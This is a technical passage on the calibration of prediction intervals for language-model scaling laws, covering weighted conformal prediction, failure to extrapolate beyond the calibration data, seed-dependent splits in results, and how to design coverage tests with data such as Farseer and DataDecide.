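Another approach is to widen the intervals automatically with distance from the data. Chen and Ferson (2026) propose a method of this kind in *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* and report better coverage than standard probabilistic methods on synthetic and benchmark datasets. For a scaling law, the rate of widening would itself be extrapolated, because no calibration run lies far enough out to check it.

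Bryant and Liu plot their 90% intervals against held-out runs from the Chinchilla and children's-story datasets, and against seven larger runs from the Farseer dataset. The two appendices that describe and plot the intervals don't include a count of how many results fell inside them. The plots show that the widths vary with the quality of the fit, but they don't establish 90% coverage.

### Weighting the errors

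When the new runs differ from the calibration runs only in how often each size occurs, weights can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues call this situation covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of results at any given input stays the same. Each calibration error gets a weight w(x), the probability density of its input x among the new cases divided by the density among the calibration cases. The error then counts with probability

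w(x_i) / (Σⱼ w(x_j) + w(x_new))

where the sum covers all the calibration cases. The remaining probability, which is the new case's own share, goes to an error of infinity because its real error is unknown. The half-width of the interval is the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution.

Suppose a team has 40 calibration runs, 30 at 10^19 FLOPs and 10 at 10^20, and expects half of its future runs to be at each size. Each smaller run gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 and each larger one 0.5/0.25 = 2. These weights add up to 40, and a new run at 10^20 adds 2, so its share of the total is 2/42, or 4.8%. This is below the 10% miss rate that a 90% interval allows, so the interval is finite.

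If only 4 of the 40 runs had been at 10^20, each of those 4 would have a weight of 5, and a new run of that size would have 5/45, or 11%, of the total weight. Because that is more than 10%, the 90% interval would be infinitely wide, even with 40 errors in total.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% conformal intervals covered 90.2% of results when the test data resembled the calibration data. When the team resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. With the correct weights it rose to 90.8%, although it varied more from one split to another because unequal weights reduce the effective number of errors. A common estimate of that number is

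n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example with 30 small runs and 10 large ones, n_eff is 30. With 36 and 4, it is about 14.

Forecasters rarely know the two densities, so Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the weights. They trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs and used its odds as weights, which gave coverage of 91.0%.

#### A target outside the data

The weights cannot help with a target beyond the largest calibration run. If all the pilots are at 10^20 FLOPs or below and the target is at 10^23, the density of calibration runs at the target is zero, so the target's weight is infinite. Every pilot's weight is zero, because no new run will be that small. All the probability therefore goes to the infinite error, and the interval contains every possible loss. The guarantee requires that any input possible among the new cases also be possible among the calibration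 cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states more generally that conformal prediction does not control errors outside the range of the calibration data.

Estimating the weights does not avoid the problem. In the wing-section test, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from the test data, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. For a scaling law, a classifier could separate the pilots from the target perfectly by compute alone. With the same limits, 100 pilots would have a combined weight of about 1 and the target a weight of 99, so a 90% interval would still be infinite.

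Weighting by compute also works only if a given amount of compute still leads to the same distribution of results. A better training recipe changes that distribution even at familiar sizes, as happened when scores on MATH rose, and weighting by compute could not have corrected for that rise.

#### Limiting the loss of coverage

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach. The forecaster chooses fixed weights in advance, for example giving more weight to the largest pilots, and accepts that coverage may fall below the nominal level. The paper proves an upper limit on the shortfall:

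coverage gap ≤ Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

R is the list of all the errors, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped. d is the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The w̃ᵢ are the weights, scaled so that they and the new case's weight add up to 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this fixed-weight conformal prediction.

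The limit depends on the scaling law's errors rather than its inputs, so a run at 10^23 FLOPs loses no coverage if the errors behave there as they do at 10^20. Ordinary split conformal prediction would then work for extrapolation, as it may have done in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simulation. But a team cannot calculate the distances without knowing how the errors behave at the target. In the wrong-floor example, every distance is 1, so with 100 equally weighted pilots the limit on the shortfall is about 99 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee any coverage.

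Conformal prediction could still support an interval for a 1,000-fold extrapolation if every calibration error came from an extrapolation of that length. Each calibration case would then be a series of pilot runs and the large run that followed it. A two-sided 90% interval would need at least 19 such cases, with recipes and targets similar enough to those of the new case for all of them to be exchangeable. A developer that kept its forecasts for many past models might be able to collect these cases, but a single series of pilots can't supply them, however many runs it contains.

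## Are the intervals calibrated for training runs larger than any in the data?

Two scaling curves can match on every pilot run but diverge at larger scales. A method that uses only the pilot runs will give the same interval for both, so its coverage at larger scales depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

### A slope that changes after the last pilot

The refitted Chinchilla law used earlier has a compute exponent of 0.178 and gives a loss of 2.553 at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.032 at 10^23. Suppose the exponent changes at 10^21 FLOPs, just beyond the largest pilot run, while the loss floor stays at 1.817.

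| Exponent above 10^21 FLOPs | Excess loss at 10^23 | Loss at 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267 | 0.142 | 1.960 |
| 0.178 (no change) | 0.215 | 2.032 |
| 0.089 | 0.324 | 2.141 |
| 0 | 0.488 | 2.305 |

The four curves are identical up to 10^21 FLOPs, so a team with six pilot runs of up to 10^20.5 FLOPs would see the same results under each. In the earlier least-squares example, such a team got a 95% interval from 2.020 to 2.045, which contains only one of the four outcomes. If the exponent halves, the result is above the upper end of the interval by almost four times the interval's width.

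Any method would need much wider intervals to avoid this problem. Suppose a method's intervals are always too narrow to contain both 2.032 and 2.141, and ignore the random scatter of the target run. Each interval then contains at most one of the two losses, whatever the pilots look like. The method's coverage if the exponent stays the same and its coverage if the exponent halves therefore add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or less. To have 90% coverage in both cases, a method's intervals would have to include both losses at least 80% of the time.

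An interval that covers all four curves must be at least 0.345 wide, which is more than the excess loss that the unchanged law predicts at the target. Forecasters narrow the interval by making assumptions about how the curve continues, such as a straight line, a prior over curves, or errors similar to earlier ones.

A team can test whether the scaling law's slope and floor stay constant only over the range of scales it has already trained. Zhao and Ren recommend holding out some pilot scales and repeating seeds, because a trend in the residuals can reveal a changing slope or floor before the team commits a larger budget. If the largest pilot run used 10^20 FLOPs, for example, this would catch a change that began at 10^19 but not one that begins at 10^21.

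### How often the shape changes

The scaling curve for downstream accuracy often changes shape. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, stayed flat and then jumped, varied too much to fit, or had no trend.

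The 39% is not the share of tasks on which a prediction interval would work. An interval for a noisy or trendless task can be calibrated if it is wide enough, and a forecaster can extrapolate a falling trend already visible in the pilots. The dangerous tasks are those whose trend turns or jumps after the last pilot. The standard is also strict, since a task that follows an S-shaped curve counts as irregular even if a logistic law would fit it well.

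The same task can also follow different trends in different experiments. The paper compares ten tasks that appeared in two studies with some of the same training corpora, and shows three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ scores had no apparent trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend emerged in the study with a wider range. A team whose pilot runs are all of similar size could therefore wrongly conclude that BoolQ scores have no trend.

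An interval for accuracy given loss is conditional on the text used to measure loss, as well as on the training recipe. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different web corpora followed the same accuracy-versus-loss curve when loss was measured on one of those corpora. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, one corpus appeared much better than the other.

Loss itself follows smoother curves, but these depend on how a team trains its pilot models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the mean squared error of the predictions by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Small models are also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, so with equal tuning effort they would tend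 to fall further short of their best achievable loss. This would make the fitted slope too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

### When results split into two groups

An interval can also mislead when the random seed determines whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. With one run per size, the trend could look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds.

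The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they simulated repeated runs. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixes of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mix.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the mix | Scores across 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
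| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Above 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, and the models near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The models' losses on the questions also formed two groups, so the split was not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

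Suppose 30% of runs score about 0.02 and the other 70% score about 0.30. A central 80% interval goes from 0.02 to 0.30. It may have adequate coverage, but nearly all of its width is a gap between the two groups, where no run scores. The mean, 0.216, is also in the gap. A planner would learn more from a forecast that gives a 70% chance of about 0.30 and a 30% chance of about 0.02.

The split into low and high groups also makes quantiles hard to extrapolate. If the probability of success rises slightly as models grow, from 8% to 12%, the 0.9 quantile jumps from the low group to the high one. A smooth quantile line fitted to smaller models would miss the jump. The pilots may also contain no successes. With a 5% success rate, ten independent pilots would all fail about 60% of the time.

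These experiments are better evidence that such splits can occur than that they affect large training runs. The language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately reset part of each one. With the same mix of data, the larger model recovered reliably but the smaller one did not.

### Changes of recipe

Even if the scaling curve for one training recipe keeps its shape, the next large model may use a different recipe. Later models scored higher on MATH than earlier models at the same compute, which *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* attributes to algorithmic progress. If recipes keep improving, a forecast based on compute alone will tend to underestimate later models' scores. Including a trend in recipe improvement would help, but that trend would also have to be extrapolated.

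For example, suppose a new training recipe is three times as compute-efficient as the old one but has the same loss floor. On the refitted Chinchilla law, the loss at 10^23 FLOPs would be 1.994 instead of 2.032, which is below the least-squares interval of 2.020 to 2.045. The team would welcome the lower loss, but if it had used the interval to choose safeguards for the model, the error could be serious.

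### What the existing tests cover

The table lists the tests of prediction intervals and capability boundaries described so far and gives the longest extrapolation in each as a multiple of compute.

| Test | Direction of extrapolation | Largest distance | Nominal level | Observed coverage | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Later in the same run | 5× | 80% | 77.6% | Real |
| *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* | Later models with familiar compute | None | 98% | 91.3% to 100%, depending on benchmark and period | Real |
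| Cai and colleagues | Larger models from known families | About 9× for Llama 3 70B | 95% | "Nearly all" | Real |
| Bryant and Liu, Farseer runs | Larger runs | 5.4× | 90% | No count reported | Real |
| Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, conformal | Larger runs | Not given in the abstract | 90% | 89.7% | Simulated |
| Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, least squares | Larger runs | Not given in the abstract | 95% | 61.3% | Simulated |

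Lee and colleagues' Bayesian network is missing because its calibration score combines many nominal levels.

The only coverage rates measured for training runs larger than any in the data come from a simulation, where the scaling law can be set to continue unchanged. On real models, the tests that give an exact coverage rate do not extrapolate to larger runs. Two other tests do, by a factor of about ten at most, but neither gives a coverage rate.

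Point forecasts have extrapolated further, up to 113 times the compute of the fitted runs for the particle-physics models described earlier. However, the accuracy of a point forecast does not show whether prediction intervals are calibrated.

### The Farseer test

The most direct test of intervals for larger language models uses the Farseer dataset, which Li and colleagues released in 2025 with a scaling law of the same name. The dataset has 404 training runs that share one recipe. Bryant and Liu averaged four pairs of repeated runs, which left 400 combinations of model size and token count. The models have 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and trained on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens from a mixture of web text, mathematics and code, without repeating any data.

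Li and colleagues had held back seven larger runs, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fitted data. Bryant and Liu fitted several scaling laws to the 400 combinations and predicted the loss of each held-back run. They repeated this on 200 bootstrap resamples of the fitted data to see how much the errors varied. Their own law had the lowest typical error, and its errors varied least.

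They also plotted 90% conformal intervals around the forecasts of three laws. They report that their own law and the Farseer law predicted losses close to the observed ones, with tight intervals. The Chinchilla law's predictions were too high, and its intervals were wider.

A factor of 5.4 is about 0.73 orders of magnitude, so this is a short extrapolation, but it is long enough to reveal some changes in the shape of the curve. Suppose the loss followed the refitted Chinchilla law up to the largest fitted run, at 10^22 FLOPs, and the exponent then halved. The loss would be 0.7% above the forecast at 1.7 times the compute and 1.9% above it at 5.4 times. In a separate test, Bryant and Liu held out the tenth of the Farseer combinations with the most compute, and their law had a typical error of about 0.5% on them. The change would therefore be hard to see in the nearest run but fairly clear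 in the furthest. A change that started at ten times the compute would not show up in any of these runs.

The calibration errors are also more relevant to this target than to a distant one. Across the dataset, model size varies by a factor of 64 and the number of tokens by a factor of 512. Fitting a law to the 40% of runs with the least compute and predicting the rest probably involves extrapolating by more than a factor of 5.4 in some cases. Success on this target would support using the method over similar distances, but a thousandfold extrapolation would again be longer than most or all of the calibration cases.

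### What seven runs can tell

Even if seven out of seven runs fell inside their intervals, that would be weak evidence of calibration. If the runs are independent and the intervals have 90% coverage, the probability of this result is 0.9^7, or 0.48. With only 70% coverage, it is still 0.08. The result would rule out coverage below about 65% at the 5% significance level, but not coverage higher than that.

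A single miss in seven tests is very weak evidence about coverage. The probability of exactly six hits is 0.37 if coverage is 90% and 0.25 if it is 70%.

More runs help slowly. If true coverage is p, the standard error of the coverage measured on n independent runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

| Independent runs | Standard error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 7 | 11 percentage points |
| 25 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 |
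| 900 | 1 |

Measuring 90% coverage with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 100 independent runs. Fewer would be enough to detect a serious failure. With 20 runs and nominal 90% intervals, five or more misses would be good evidence that coverage is too low, because calibrated intervals would produce that many misses only 4% of the time. This test would detect the problem 76% of the time if true coverage were 70%, but only 17% of the time if it were 85%.

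### Why checkpoints and tasks are not independent

A single run can supply thousands of forecasts, one for each combination of checkpoint and benchmark, but they all share the run's seed, training data and hyperparameters. A model that does better than expected at one checkpoint will probably do so at the next. A data problem that hurts one reading benchmark may hurt several others.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters. If each of R runs provides m forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between hits on two forecasts from the same run, the forecasts are worth about

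n_eff = R·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hu and colleagues tested 18 runs on 66 tasks. One forecast per task would give 1,188 forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, which is an invented value, these would be worth about 85 independent forecasts, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth 35. Adding checkpoints cannot raise the number above R/ρ, which is 90 in the first case and 36 in the second. A standard error calculated from 1,188 independent forecasts would be about four to six times too small.

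Forecast errors for separate runs are not fully independent if the forecasts come from one fitted curve. In the Farseer test, all seven forecasts for a given law depend on the same 400 combinations. If the curve is too low at twice the compute, it will probably also be too low at five times. The seven runs therefore provide seven samples of random scatter but only one test of whether the curve keeps its shape. Estimating how often the shape changes requires many separate series of runs, preferably with different recipes.

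### A sound test of coverage

A test of intervals for larger runs would imitate the decision that a team faces, over and over, with past data.

1. The tester collects many series of training runs, with one recipe for each series.
2. In each series, the tester sorts the runs by compute and sets a cut-off.
3. The forecasting method receives only the runs below the cut-off, including any that it needs for calibration.
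4. The tester records an interval for every run above the cut-off, along with its extrapolation distance from the largest run below.
5. The tester moves the cut-off and repeats the forecasts.
6. For each range of distances, the tester reports coverage, misses at each end, width and the interval score.

Bryant and Liu use a similar procedure with moving cut-offs, but they use the errors to set the width of an interval for a later forecast. To turn the procedure into a test, one would have to build an interval at each cut-off from the errors at earlier cut-offs, then check it against runs above that cut-off. This uses up the data quickly. The lowest cut-offs, which give the longest extrapolations, leave few runs for both fitting and calibration.

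Moving cut-offs produce many more short extrapolations than long ones, so pooled coverage can hide poor calibration at long distances. Suppose 70% of forecasts are for runs less than half an order of magnitude away, 20% are for runs between half and one order of magnitude away, and 10% are for runs further out. If nominal 90% intervals cover 91%, 84% and 62% of outcomes in the three ranges, pooled coverage is 87%. That figure looks acceptable, but the intervals are poor at the distances that matter most for a large run.

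The interval score penalizes width, so a method can't score well just by giving very wide intervals. Suppose one method's 90% intervals for distant runs are 0.40 wide and contain every result. A second method's intervals are 0.10 wide and miss 10% of results, by 0.02 on average. The wide intervals have an average score of 0.40. The narrow ones average 0.10 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.14, which is much better because lower scores are better.

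The tester should compute error bars by resampling whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints and tasks together. If the question is how often a curve changes shape, they should resample whole series instead. Otherwise, hundreds of overlapping forecasts from a few series would make the coverage estimate look far more precise than it is.

#### Data for a long-distance test

The full DataDecide collection would allow a thousandfold extrapolation in compute at small scales. Hu and colleagues used only its larger sizes, but it has models from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with a target of 100 training tokens per parameter. Compute is therefore about 600 times the square of the parameter count, and ranges from roughly 10^16 to 6×10^20 FLOPs. A tester could fit each law to models of up to about 30 million parameters and predict the results of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same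 corpus.

With 25 corpora, this would give 25 series. If they were independent, the standard error at 90% coverage would be six percentage points. But the series share rules for setting hyperparameters, so a single change in curve shape could affect them all. The smallest models are also the most sensitive to tuning, which could make the test harder than a forecast from well-tuned pilots.

Even a successful test would not show whether the intervals are calibrated above 10^21 FLOPs. Only developers with many large runs could test that directly, and Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share even their pretraining loss trends. A developer could start by recording an interval before each large run and keeping the result whether or not the model is released. Recording the interval beforehand would also prevent hindsight from influencing the choice of formula, which is hard to rule out when researchers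 test intervals on finished runs.
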